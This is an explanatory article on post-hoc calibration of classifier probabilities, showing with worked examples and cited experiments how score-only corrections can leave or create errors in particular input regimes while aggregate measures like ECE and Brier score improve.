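# Whether post-hoc calibration of AI model outputs hides failures in particular kinds of input

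## What post-hoc calibration corrects and how its success is measured

Post-hoc calibration is the adjustment of a trained model's probabilities so that they match observed outcomes. Many predictive models give a probability with each answer, such as a 0.8 probability that a scan shows a tumour. These probabilities are often wrong in a consistent way, and often too high. Instead of retraining the model, an analyst uses labelled cases it has not seen to learn a map from the old probabilities to better ones, then applies that map to the model's later outputs. *h-calibration* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) traces the study of calibration back to weather forecasting. Output correction applies the same idea to numerical outputs, as when a forecaster subtracts the average error of past temperature forecasts from the next one.

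Both repairs work on averages, but a model's errors can vary across inputs. A regime is a set of inputs, conditions or times within which the errors behave alike, whether or not anyone has named it. If a model is badly overconfident in one regime and well calibrated in another, a repair fitted to both together can look complete and still be wrong in each. Whether the repair then hides a failure depends on what "hides" means and how one measures success.

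### Scores, outcomes and two kinds of agreement

Suppose a spam filter gives each of 400 messages a score of 0.9, which is the probability it assigns to its prediction that the message is spam. The outcome is 1 if the message is spam and 0 otherwise. At that score, about 360 of the messages should be spam, but only 280 are, so the true rate is 0.7. The signed error is the true rate minus the score, here −0.2. A negative signed error means the filter is overconfident, and a positive one means it is underconfident.

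Score-level calibration requires this error to be zero at every score. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | S = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1, where S is the score and Y is the outcome. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) states the same condition for classifiers with many classes, where the score is the model's confidence in its chosen class and the outcome is whether that choice was correct. Because the probability is conditioned only on the score, the requirement applies to all messages that received 0.9, taken together, and puts no separate constraint on the ones written in Spanish or the ones that arrived in December.

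A much weaker requirement is that the mean score equal the overall rate of the outcome. The two are easy to confuse, since people describe both as being right on average. Suppose the filter has handled 1,000 messages and, for simplicity, gives only three different scores:

| Score | Messages | Spam among them | True rate | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 120 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 0.5 | 0 |
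| 0.9 | 400 | 280 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

The mean score is 0.5, which exactly matches the share of messages that are spam (500 of 1,000). The filter's scores are still off by 0.2 on four messages in five, but the errors at the two ends of the score range cancel in the mean.

A reliability diagram shows the cancellation. It groups cases into bins by score and plots the true rate in each bin against the mean score. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The filter's points lie above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, as is usual when scores are pushed too far towards 0 and 1. Guo and colleagues caution that the diagram does not show how many cases each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may represent very few cases.

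Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It takes the absolute gap in each bin, weights it by the bin's share of the cases, and adds up:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |rate_m − score_m|

where bin m holds n_m of the n cases. For the spam filter this gives 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.16. The absolute value stops errors in different bins from cancelling. It does nothing about errors that cancel inside a bin, since the subtraction happens only after the averaging. The number also depends on where the analyst puts the bin edges: as Huang and colleagues point out, zero error under one binning does not guarantee a small error under another. (ECE is noisy on small samples as well, which matters once one computes it regime by regime.)

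Maximum calibration error is stricter than ECE because it reports the largest error in any bin rather than the average across bins. It still groups predictions by score, so it identifies the range of scores with the worst calibration, not the kind of input.

The other common measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) credits it to Brier (1950). A spam message with a score of 0.9 contributes (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, and a harmless one with the same score contributes 0.81. Of the 400 high-scoring messages, 70% are spam, so they average 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. The other two rows of the table also average 0.25, so the filter's overall Brier score is 0.25. A filter that gave every message 0.5 would have the same Brier score and an ECE of zero.

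That comparison shows why the Brier score and ECE can give different results. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. It penalises both miscalibration and failure to tell cases apart, while ECE measures only miscalibration.

### The corrections and what they take in

The three best-known methods all learn a map on held-out labelled cases without changing the model, but they differ in the shape of that map.

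Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve. It takes the model's raw output z, typically the logit, which for a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), and returns

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·z + b)))

The analyst chooses a and b to minimise the log loss on the held-out cases, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. John Platt proposed the method in 1999 for support vector machines, which output a decision value rather than a probability. His version replaces the outcomes 1 and 0 with slightly softened targets, (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for positive cases and 1/(N₋ + 2) for negative ones, where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of positive and negative cases. With 500 of each, the targets are about 0.998 and 0.002.

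*A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, by Lin, Lin and Weng, derives the gradient of this fitting problem. At the optimum the gradient is zero, so two sums over the held-out cases must be zero. The first is the sum of (target − fitted probability), which makes the mean fitted probability equal the mean target. The second is the same sum with each term multiplied by the raw output, which removes any remaining linear relation between the error and the raw output. Both sums are taken over all the cases together and use no other information about each case.

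Temperature scaling drops b and keeps a single positive number T, the temperature. Each logit is divided by T before the model turns logits into probabilities, so with several classes

q_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

and the analyst again picks T by minimising log loss on held-out data. A T above 1 pulls probabilities towards uniformity. Because dividing every logit by the same number does not change which is largest, the predicted class, and with it the accuracy, stays as it was. For the spam filter the best T is about 2.6. It takes 0.9 to 0.7 and 0.1 to 0.3 and leaves 0.5 in place, so ECE falls from 0.16 to zero and the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.218.

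The example favors temperature scaling because the errors at the two ends are symmetric. Guo and colleagues show that fitting T imposes a single condition, that the average logit of the true class must equal the average of all logits weighted by their corrected probabilities. Because temperature scaling has no intercept to adjust, it does not in general guarantee even that the mean score matches the mean outcome.

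Isotonic regression assumes only that the curve never falls, not that it follows a particular formula. It finds the non-decreasing map with the smallest squared error on the held-out cases. The standard algorithm sorts the cases by score, starts with each outcome as its own fitted value, and merges neighbours wherever a value is higher than the next, replacing both with their mean. Outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 1 in order of score become 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1. The result is a step function, and each step equals the observed rate among the fitting cases whose scores it covers. For the spam filter, the steps are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, as before.

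All three maps take only the model's raw output f(x) for an input x and return a corrected score g(f(x)). Two messages with the same raw output therefore get the same corrected score, whatever their language or sender. An analyst can correct a model this way without access to its workings or its inputs, which is a large part of the appeal. But ignoring the input also causes problems when cases from different regimes have the same raw output but different true probabilities. The loss from giving such cases the same score is called grouping loss.

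For numerical outputs the simplest correction is cruder still. The forecaster averages (forecast − observation) over past cases, calls the result the mean bias, and subtracts it from every new forecast. On the past cases the mean error becomes exactly zero, and the mean squared error drops by the square of the bias. No property of the individual case enters, not even the size of the forecast. (Quantile mapping, a more elaborate correction, matches the whole distribution of the forecasts to that of the observations.)

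### How well the corrections do by the usual measures

Zadrozny and Elkan introduced binning methods to machine learning in 2001 and isotonic regression in 2002. Neural networks hardly seemed to need either at the time. In *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) found that neural networks were well calibrated without correction, while naive Bayes classifiers pushed their probabilities towards 0 and 1. They reported that boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines gave the best probabilities after correction.

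Twelve years later, Guo and colleagues found that larger networks no longer had this property. Their explanation is that a network that already classifies almost all its training cases correctly can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence. In one run on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network was overfitting to the log loss.

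Temperature scaling cut the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26% and left its error rate at 27.83%. Isotonic regression cut ECE to 4.99%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method that fits a full matrix of weights between the 100 classes, overfitted the held-out set and left ECE at 25.49%, worse than no correction. On a set of Reuters news articles, where ECE was already low, temperature scaling raised it slightly, from 0.85% to 0.91%. Guo and colleagues state that all these results assume training, held-out and test data come from the same distribution.

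*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, May 2026) is the most extensive comparison to date. It tests dozens of calibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments, each pairing a dataset with a model, across tabular data and images. It ranks methods by the change in Brier score rather than by ECE because the constant forecast discussed above, which predicts the base rate for every case, is roughly calibrated but useless. Applying a map to a model's scores cannot improve the model's ability to tell cases apart, so any fall in the Brier score must come from better calibration. Any information the map discards adds to the Brier score.

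On two-class problems, the best methods were quadratic scaling (Platt's curve with a squared term), Platt scaling on logits, and the closely related beta calibration. With more classes, the best was structured matrix scaling, which reduces overfitting in matrix scaling by penalising its weights. On image tasks with several classes, the best method beat about 95% of the alternatives in an average experiment, while the uncorrected model beat fewer than 20%. But for classical models on two-class tabular data, no method consistently improved on the uncorrected scores.

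The ranking depended on the measure. In the same tabular experiments, binning with equal numbers of cases per bin ranked first of twenty entries on ECE, with an average improvement of 0.024. It ranked last on the Brier score, which worsened by 0.004, although the uncertainty around that figure includes zero.

Berta and colleagues compute all their measures over the whole test set, as Guo and colleagues did. Their ranking of calibration maps is good evidence about which map to choose for the average case, but it provides no evidence about whether the top-ranked map is right for any particular kind of input. The ranking also does not yet cover language models.

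### Three things "hides" can mean

Suppose that 200 of the 400 messages with a score of 0.9 are in English and 200 are in Spanish. The 280 spam messages in the table consist of 180 English ones, a rate of 0.9, and 100 Spanish ones, a rate of 0.5. The filter was perfectly calibrated on these English messages and overconfident by 0.4 on the Spanish ones. Any of the three methods changes the score of all 400 messages to 0.7.

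In the mildest sense of "hide", the correction hides regime errors by leaving them in place. It shrank the signed error on the Spanish messages from −0.4 to −0.2 but did not remove it. This claim is easy to establish and hardly a criticism of the correction, since the error came from the model and a map that takes only the score as input could not have removed it.

Corrections that create or enlarge errors are a more serious problem. The English messages had no error before the correction and have an error of +0.2 after it, which raises their Brier score from 0.09 to 0.13. Corrections to numerical forecasts can do the same. If temperature forecasts are 5 degrees too warm on clear nights and 1 degree too cold on cloudy nights, and the two are equally common, the mean bias is 2 degrees too warm. Subtracting 2 degrees from every forecast leaves those for clear nights 3 degrees too warm and makes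 those for cloudy nights 3 degrees too cold, three times their original error. To show this harm, a study needs the errors in each regime both before and after the correction, and many report only the errors after it.

The failures become fully hidden in the evaluation, because the usual measure, ECE, indicates success while the errors within each language remain. For the 400 messages, the gap that enters ECE falls from 0.2 to zero and the Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.21, but the average absolute error across the two languages stays at 0.2. The correction also removes a warning. The old ECE showed that something was wrong at high scores, though not for which messages, and an engineer who investigated might have found the Spanish ones. The fault here lies in what people choose to measure, and a table of errors by language would reveal the failures without any change to the correction.

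## Why a correction based on the score alone cannot separate regimes

The English and Spanish messages with a score of 0.9 received the same corrected score because nothing in the correction's input distinguished them. More held-out data or a better-fitting curve would not have changed that. The limit follows from a short argument:

1. The correction's only input is the model's score.
2. Cases from different regimes can have the same score.
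3. At that score, the true rates in those regimes can differ.
4. So the correction gives both regimes one value, which is wrong for at least one of them.

Suppose a program reads scanned words and gives its confidence that each reading is correct. Half the words are printed and half are handwritten. The program reads every printed word correctly but only one handwritten word in five, and it gives every reading a score of 0.9. The accuracy rates of 1.0 and 0.2 average 0.6, so calibration moves every score to 0.6. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) uses the same rates for a cancer-risk model, where a calibrated score of 0.6 can cover one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do.

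| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Score of every word | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Signed error, printed | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Signed error, handwritten | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Brier score, printed | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Brier score, handwritten | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Brier score, all words | 0.33 | 0.24 |

The correction is a large improvement over all words, but it makes the scores for printed words worse. Those scores were nearly right before, and their absolute error has grown from 0.1 to 0.4, while the absolute error for handwritten words has fallen from 0.7 to 0.4. The average of the two is 0.4 both before and after. Any shared score between 0.2 and 1.0 would give the same average, because moving the score towards one true rate moves it equally far from the other. Squared error is lowest at a shared score of 0.6, because it penalises one large error more than two moderate ones, so the Brier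 score improves. A reliability diagram drawn after the correction has a single point, which lies on the diagonal.

### Where the argument can fail

For two-class problems, the first premise describes the three best-known corrections. With more classes, it needs qualifying, because a correction can use the whole vector of scores. Suppose a network has a confidence of 0.9 in its chosen class. If the remaining 0.1 is all on one other class, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence to 0.75, but if it is split equally between two classes, the same temperature lowers the confidence to 0.68. A correction of this kind can therefore separate regimes to the extent that their score vectors differ, but it still cannot treat cases with the same vector differently.

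The conclusion does not hold if the correction also uses features of the input. If those features include whether a word is handwritten, the correction can return 1.0 for print and 0.2 for handwriting, which lowers the Brier score to 0.08. Some methods do this, but they need the right features and enough labelled cases of each kind of input.

The premise that the regimes share scores can also fail. If the program had given printed words 0.95 and handwritten words 0.85, the score would have identified the regime, and isotonic regression would have moved the two scores to 1.0 and 0.2. If those scores had been reversed, isotonic regression would have moved both to 0.6, because its output cannot decrease as the score rises. Real scores are seldom exactly equal, but this helps little because a map with two parameters, or one that averages over neighbouring cases, has to treat nearly equal scores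 nearly alike.

Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, gives the general condition for avoiding the problem. A score is sufficient if the full input adds no information about the outcome beyond the score, so that P(Y = 1 | X) = P(Y = 1 | S), where X is the input, S the score and Y the outcome. This holds whenever the score ranks all cases in exactly the order of their true probabilities, with ties only where the true probabilities tie. An increasing curve can then turn every score into the true probability. Zadrozny and Elkan wrote in their 2002 paper on isotonic regression that most supervised learning methods produce scores that rank cases in this way. Tasche finds this very plausible if "true probability" means the rate among cases with the same score, but much less plausible if it means the probability given the full input, because the score would then need a rank correlation of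 1 with a quantity that nobody observes. The reading program's score is not sufficient, because it gives tied scores to words whose true rates are 1.0 and 0.2.

The remaining premise is that true rates differ. If the program had read 60% of the words correctly in both print and handwriting, a score of 0.6 would have been right for both. One correction is enough whenever the regimes have the same true rate at each score. Handwriting can still be much harder to read than print, provided the program gives handwritten words correspondingly lower scores. Testing whether real models meet this condition requires a measure of how much true rates vary among cases with the same score.

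### What the correction removes and what it leaves

Three probabilities are involved. S is the score. C is the observed rate among all cases with that score, so a perfect calibration map replaces S with C. Q is the true probability given the full input, P(Y = 1 | X). The expected Brier score splits into three parts:

E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[(Q − Y)²]

The first term is the calibration loss. The second is the grouping loss, which for the Brier score is the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same score, averaged over scores. The third is the irreducible loss, which remains even if the model gives every case its true probability. The cross terms vanish because C is the mean of Q among cases with the same score and Q is the mean of Y among cases with the same input. Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*,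 prove that such a split exists for every proper scoring rule, including the log loss.

For the scanned words, the calibration loss before the correction is (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09. Each true rate lies 0.4 from the mean of 0.6, so the grouping loss is 0.4² = 0.16. Printed words have no irreducible loss and handwritten words have 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the average irreducible loss is 0.08.

| | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score |
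|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| After correction | 0 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

The correction has removed all the error it could. Two thirds of the remaining Brier score of 0.24 comes from grouping, but a perfect model would also score 0.24 on a task where every word had a 0.6 chance of being read correctly. Neither the Brier score nor the calibration error distinguishes the two situations.

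Accuracy may not distinguish the regimes either. Suppose two equally common regimes with true rates of 0.6 and 0.8 share a score of 0.7. The score is calibrated, and a decision threshold of 0.5 puts every case on the correct side, yet no case has the right probability. Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct calibrated classifiers that have the best possible accuracy but whose scores are wrong almost everywhere. They also collect passages from well-regarded works that describe calibrated scores as the true probabilities of individual cases.

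Kull and Flach give an example that shows where grouping loss comes from. Their model gives four of eight cases a score of 0.9. Two of these have a true rate of 1.0 and two have 0.5, so calibration moves all four to 0.75. The other four cases have a score of 0.3 and a true rate of 0.5, and calibration corrects them completely. The true rates depend on one of two features in the data, while the model computes its score from the other. Kull and Flach then compare this model with one that gives the last four cases 0.4 instead of 0.3. The second model has a better Brier score before calibration, but the two are identical afterwards because both group the same cases.

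Tasche therefore suggests "information gap loss" as another name for grouping loss, which results from information in the input that the score does not capture. He credits Murphy and Winkler with observing in 1977 that this loss can remain even when calibration given the score is perfect.

Grouping loss is itself an average, so it can be small even when the scores are badly wrong in a rare regime. If a share w of the cases at some score belongs to one regime, the rest belongs to another, and the true rates differ by d, the grouping loss at that score is w(1 − w)d². When handwritten words make up 10% of the total instead of half, the overall rate is 0.92. The original score of 0.9 then looks almost perfectly calibrated, and the grouping loss is only 0.058. After correction, the handwritten words have a signed error of −0.72, slightly worse than before.

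Whether a failure shows up in the grouping loss also depends on what counts as input. If the scans are so blurred that they hold no trace of whether a word was printed or handwritten, the true probability given the scan is 0.6 for every word, so the grouping loss is zero and the irreducible loss is 0.24. The program still fails on handwriting just as often, but the failure is now included in the irreducible loss, as if it were chance. Someone could find it from the original pages but not from the scans.

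### Why a better curve does not help

A map is one-to-one if it always gives different scores different corrected scores. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a non-zero slope are both one-to-one. After such a map, the cases that share a corrected score are exactly the cases that shared a score before. The true probabilities within each set of cases therefore have the same variance as before, so the grouping loss is unchanged.

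Isotonic regression and binning can merge scores. Perez-Lebel and colleagues derive the effect:

new grouping loss = old grouping loss + E[Var(C | S′)]

where S′ is the corrected score. The added term is the variance of the observed rates among the scores that the map has merged. It cannot be negative, and it is zero if the merged scores had the same observed rate.

For example, we can add as many typewritten words as there are printed and handwritten words combined, each with a score and a true rate of 0.8. Averaged over all the words, the grouping loss is now 0.08, all of it from the words scored 0.9. The observed rate is 0.8 at a score of 0.8 but 0.6 at a score of 0.9. Isotonic regression cannot map a higher score to a lower value, so it maps both scores to 0.7. This merger raises the grouping loss by 0.01, to 0.09. The Brier score still improves from 0.245 to 0.21, because the calibration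 loss of 0.045 is removed. A map that could reverse the order of the scores would have reached 0.20.

So the choice of curve can add to the grouping loss, but only a method with access to more than the score can reduce it.

### Estimating a loss that depends on unknown probabilities

Calibration loss is fairly easy to estimate because it requires only the observed rate at each score. Grouping loss is harder to estimate because it depends on the true probability for each case, and a case usually has only one outcome. Perez-Lebel and colleagues address this by averaging over regions of the input. Nobody can observe the true probability that a program will read a particular scanned word correctly, but one can count how many words it read correctly in a region of the data.

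Their procedure first sorts the cases into bins by score, using 15 bins in their experiments. Within each bin, a decision tree fitted on half of the data splits the cases into regions whose outcomes differ as much as possible. For neural networks, the tree uses the output of the penultimate layer, from which the network computes its final scores. The analyst then uses the other half of the data to compute the outcome rate in each region and the variance of these rates around the bin's overall rate. Using separate data keeps differences that exist only in the cases used to fit the tree from inflating the variance.

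This raw variance is usually too high, because small regions have different observed rates by chance alone. Take 200 cases with an identical true probability of 0.6 and split them into 20 regions of 10. Their grouping loss is zero, but the expected variance of the region rates is about 0.023. The correction subtracts an estimate of this sampling variance:

Σ (n_j / n) · r_j(1 − r_j) / (n_j − 1) − r(1 − r) / (n − 1)

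where region j holds n_j of the bin's n cases and has an observed rate of r_j, and r is the rate for the whole bin. In the example its expected value equals the spurious 0.023.

A further subtraction corrects for binning, which merges different scores and so adds grouping loss that the original model did not have. The analyst fits a smooth calibration curve, computes its variance within each bin and subtracts it. For a calibrated two-class model and 15 equal bins, the subtracted amount is at most about 0.001, but it can be much larger for a badly miscalibrated model.

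The corrected variance estimates only a lower bound on the grouping loss, because true probabilities also vary inside each region, which the procedure does not capture. If the tree had split the scanned words by length instead of by print and handwriting, it might have found nothing. In simulations with a known grouping loss, the bound came close to the true value when the regions were fine enough, while the uncorrected variance was far too high. A high estimate is therefore good evidence of a problem, but a low one is weaker evidence that none exists. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that identifying models free of grouping loss would require an upper bound.

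*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) describes a more direct alternative, which measures how far the calibrated scores are from the predictions of a high-capacity reference model, used in place of the true probabilities. This estimates the whole grouping loss instead of bounding it, but the reference model's errors affect the estimate.

### How much grouping loss trained networks have

In their main vision experiment, Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 networks trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The test images came from ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 images of paintings, toys, tattoos, origami and other renditions of 200 of those classes. They measured both losses for each network's confidence in its chosen class, before and after isotonic regression. They fitted the regression on half of the ImageNet-R images, so the correction had the advantage of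 labelled data from the new domain.

They also tested BART, a language model, on questions from Yahoo Answers. The model received the title of a question and a statement such as "This text is about Science & Mathematics", and gave its confidence that the statement was true. It had been fine-tuned on five of the ten topics, and they tested it separately on those five and on the five unseen ones.

| Model and test data | Accuracy | Calibration loss, before → after | Grouping loss (lower bound), before → after |
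|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Tiny, ImageNet-R | 29.0% | 0.017 → 0.000 | 0.036 → 0.039 |
| ViT B-16, ImageNet-R | 30.1% | 0.044 → 0.000 | 0.019 → 0.021 |
| Inception, ImageNet-R | 27.3% | 0.200 → 0.000 | 0.006 → 0.009 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet-R | 12.6% | 0.063 → 0.000 | 0.003 → 0.003 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny, ImageNet-1K | 82.1% | 0.028 → 0.000 | 0.002 → 0.002 |
| BART, unseen topics | 71.1% | 0.091 → 0.000 | 0.015 → 0.015 |
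| BART, seen topics | 88.2% | 0.026 → 0.000 | 0.000 → 0.000 |

On ImageNet-R, isotonic regression brought the calibration loss to 0.001 or less for all 15 networks, while the estimated grouping loss changed by at most 0.003. The estimate fell slightly for five networks, but a correction based on the score alone cannot lower the true grouping loss, so changes of this size are probably estimation error.

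The remaining loss was substantial for some networks. A grouping loss of 0.039 corresponds to a root-mean-square gap of about 0.2 between the calibrated score and the true probability, and the real gap is probably larger because the estimate is a lower bound. After correction, ConvNeXt Tiny was strongly overconfident in one part of its feature space and underconfident in another. ConvNeXt and ViT had nearly the same accuracy but very different grouping losses, so accuracy would not have shown which network had the larger problem. When the researchers inspected the images, the regions seemed to reflect how realistic an image was and which type of rendition it showed. The networks did better than average on sketches and worse on embroidery, cartoons and tattoos.

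On data like their training data, however, a single correction seems to have been enough on average for these models. After correction, a wider set of 27 networks had estimated grouping losses between −0.001 and 0.002 on the ImageNet-1K validation photographs, which is little or nothing. (Estimates can be negative because of the subtractions.) BART likewise had no measurable grouping loss on the topics from its fine-tuning. These findings fit the good results that Guo and colleagues obtained with temperature scaling, also on data like the training data.

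A plausible reason is that training itself reduces grouping loss. Minimising log loss on photographs pushes a network to give different scores to photographs with different true rates, but it does not do the same for tattoos and embroidery that are absent from the training data. The experiments do not test this explanation. Grouping loss also varies between kinds of departure from the training data. When the researchers added artificial snow to the ImageNet photographs, ConvNeXt Tiny had a grouping loss of 0.021, compared with 0.008 when each photograph received one of 19 corruptions at random. They guess that the errors from different corruptions partly cancelled within the regions, which would make grouping loss look lower on the mixed data than on any one corruption.

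These figures date from 2022 and describe image classifiers of that time and earlier, so they are weak evidence of the size of the effect in current models. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) extended the measurement to generative language models. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) applied the estimator to six pretrained text models on 14 hate-speech datasets to predict how much users would gain from different repairs. Of the five score-only corrections it compared, isotonic regression led to the best decisions, ahead of two newer, more elaborate methods. Fine-tuning the last layer, or training decision trees on the model's internal representation together with its score, gave larger gains but took up to about ten million times as much computation as isotonic regression. The paper also tested replacing each score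 with the observed rate among cases that share both its score bin and its region of the input, which reuses the regions from the grouping-loss estimate. This took less computation than the other methods that use the input, but its gains were smaller.

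## Calibration error along a known input variable

To estimate grouping loss, an analyst must first find regions of the input in which true rates differ. Someone who already suspects a particular variable, such as a patient's age, can skip that search and check the scores along the variable directly. Kelly and Smyth (2023), in *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, propose a measure for this, the variable-based expected calibration error (VECE). It has the same form as ECE, but each bin holds cases of similar age instead of cases with similar scores:

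VECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − score_b|

Here bin b covers a range of the variable and holds n_b of the n cases. In those cases, accuracy_b is the share that the model classifies correctly, and score_b is the model's mean confidence in its chosen class. The variable can be something other than a model input, such as the length of a text or the time people needed to label an image.

Kelly and Smyth's first example is a neural network that predicts cardiovascular disease, which they trained on 49,000 patient records and tested on 15,000. After Platt scaling, its ECE was 0.74% and its reliability diagram lay almost on the diagonal, but its VECE along age was 2.04%. To locate the error, they plot the model's actual error rate and the error rate implied by its scores as smoothed curves against age, each with a 95% confidence band. They call this a variable-based calibration plot. At age 45,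 the accuracy was about 79% and the mean score 76%. The model was underconfident by more than five points for younger patients and clearly overconfident for older ones.

With ten bins of 1,500 patients, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an average gap of just under one percentage point by chance. The ECE of 0.74% is therefore indistinguishable from zero, while the VECE of 2.04% reflects a real error, though a modest one on average.

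### Why the measures agree before correction and separate after it

If a model is overconfident at every score and at every age, all the gaps in both formulas have the same sign. No gaps would cancel even without the absolute values, so both sums reduce to the mean score minus the overall accuracy. Kelly and Smyth prove that the two measures are equal in this case, and also when a model is underconfident everywhere. Either measure will therefore show that such a model has a problem, but neither will show which inputs have the worst scores.

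Post-hoc calibration usually brings the mean score close to the overall accuracy, so the remaining errors are positive for some cases and negative for others. ECE and VECE both miss errors that cancel within a bin. ECE's bins group cases with similar scores, which is why the errors on printed and handwritten words cancelled, while VECE's bins group people of similar age.

Kelly and Smyth construct cases with K classes in which ECE approaches zero while VECE approaches 0.5 − 1/(2K). The model's confidence can range from 1/K (a pure guess) to 1, and they place all its scores within a small distance α of the midpoint of that range. Accuracy is close to 1 in one half of the variable's range and close to 1/K in the other, so the average accuracy at each score is near the midpoint. ECE is then α/4 and VECE is 0.5 − 1/(2K) − α/2. With two classes and α = 0.04, the scores lie between 0.71 and 0.79,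 ECE is 0.01 and VECE is 0.23. As α shrinks to zero, VECE rises to 0.25 with two classes and 0.45 with ten.

These values are not upper limits, because the construction keeps accuracy at chance or better in both halves. For example, a two-class model might give every case a score of 0.6 but be right about all of the younger 60% of cases and wrong about all of the older 40%. Its ECE would be zero and its VECE would be 0.48.

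VECE can also miss errors that ECE detects. If a model is right equally often at every age and every score, but half its scores are far too low and half are far too high, the errors cancel within each age band. VECE is then zero while ECE approaches 0.5 − 1/(2K), so an analyst needs both measures.

### The Adult Income experiment

The clearest experimental case uses 48,842 records from the 1994 US Census. Kelly and Smyth trained a small neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, fitted several corrections on 2,500 held-out records and tested them on 13,781 others. Beta calibration resembles Platt scaling, but its curve can have different shapes near 0 and near 1. Scaling-binning fits a curve and then averages its output within bins. The last row shows Kelly and Smyth's own correction, which also uses age.

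| Correction | ECE | VECE along age |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.67% | 20.67% |
| Platt scaling | 4.57% | 10.13% |
| Scaling-binning | 2.27% | 9.25% |
| Beta calibration | 1.65% | 9.59% |
| Calibration that uses age | 1.64% | 2.11% |

Before calibration, the network was nearly 100% confident at every age. Its accuracy was 79.1%, and it made far more errors on people around 50 than on younger or older people. Because the scores barely varied with age, a calibration map that took only the score as input could do little except lower them all by about the same amount. After beta calibration, the model was overconfident for people aged 35 to 65 and underconfident for everyone else.

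The correction more than halved VECE for age, but ECE fell by 92%, which greatly overstates the improvement at particular ages. At the worst age the gap was still about 23 points, although Kelly and Smyth warn that this maximum is hard to estimate from small samples. The correction probably made some scores worse. If the corrected score was about 0.79 at every age, it was further from the model's actual accuracy than the original score wherever the error rate was below about 10%. That was probably the case for the youngest adults, few of whom earned that much.

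The correction also made it possible to rank the variables by calibration error. Before correction, the network had a VECE of 20.67% along all six continuous variables, as the equality result predicts. After beta calibration, VECE was 9.95% along years of education, 9.59% along age, 7.94% along weekly working hours, 5.06% along a census weight, and 1.50% along both capital gains and capital losses. For an analyst who measures error by variable, removing the overall error therefore makes errors on particular kinds of input easier to see.

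### Cases where the score was nearly enough

Kelly and Smyth also tested three other models. The middle column for each measure gives the result for the score-only correction with the lowest ECE, which was beta calibration for the Yelp reviews, Platt scaling for the bank customers and Dirichlet calibration (a version of beta calibration for several classes) for the images.

| Data and variable | ECE: none | ECE: score only | ECE: with variable | VECE: none | VECE: score only | VECE: with variable |
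|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, length | 1.93% | 1.73% | 1.70% | 1.93% | 0.37% | 0.23% |
| Bank customers, age | 4.69% | 2.38% | 2.10% | 4.69% | 2.83% | 0.52% |
| CIFAR-10H images, annotators' reaction time | 1.90% | 0.80% | 1.18% | 1.92% | 1.12% | 0.86% |

The Yelp model, a fine-tuned version of the language model BERT, predicts whether a review is positive. Beta calibration cut its VECE along review length by four fifths without using the length. Given the model's 98% accuracy and nearly 2,000 reviews per bin, chance alone would produce a VECE of about 0.25%, so little average error remained to correct. The model was still overconfident on very short reviews, however. ECE hardly changed, the opposite of the Adult Income result.

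The good result across review lengths has two plausible explanations. The model was wrong on only 2% of reviews, which left little room for large differences between short and long ones. It may also have given lower scores to the very short and very long reviews, on which it made more errors, so the correction could account for length using the score alone. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

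### Putting the variable into the correction

The repair that Kelly and Smyth tested adapts an earlier method called probability calibration trees. It has three steps:

1. Fit a decision tree on the held-out cases that predicts the outcome from the chosen variable alone. The tree has at most two levels of splits, so it produces at most four ranges of the variable.
2. Require each range to contain at least a tenth of the held-out cases.
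3. Fit a separate beta calibration map within each range, or a Dirichlet map if there are more than two classes.

They also tried adding the variable to a single beta calibration map. With age v and original score s, the corrected log-odds become

a·ln(s) − b·ln(1 − s) + c + d·v

For the Adult Income and bank data, they also added a squared term, because a straight line cannot represent errors that peak in middle age. The method beat the tree on Adult Income, with an ECE of 1.49% and a VECE of 1.87%. It did worse than the tree on the bank data, with a VECE of 1.13% against 0.52%, and on Yelp it did not improve on ordinary beta calibration.

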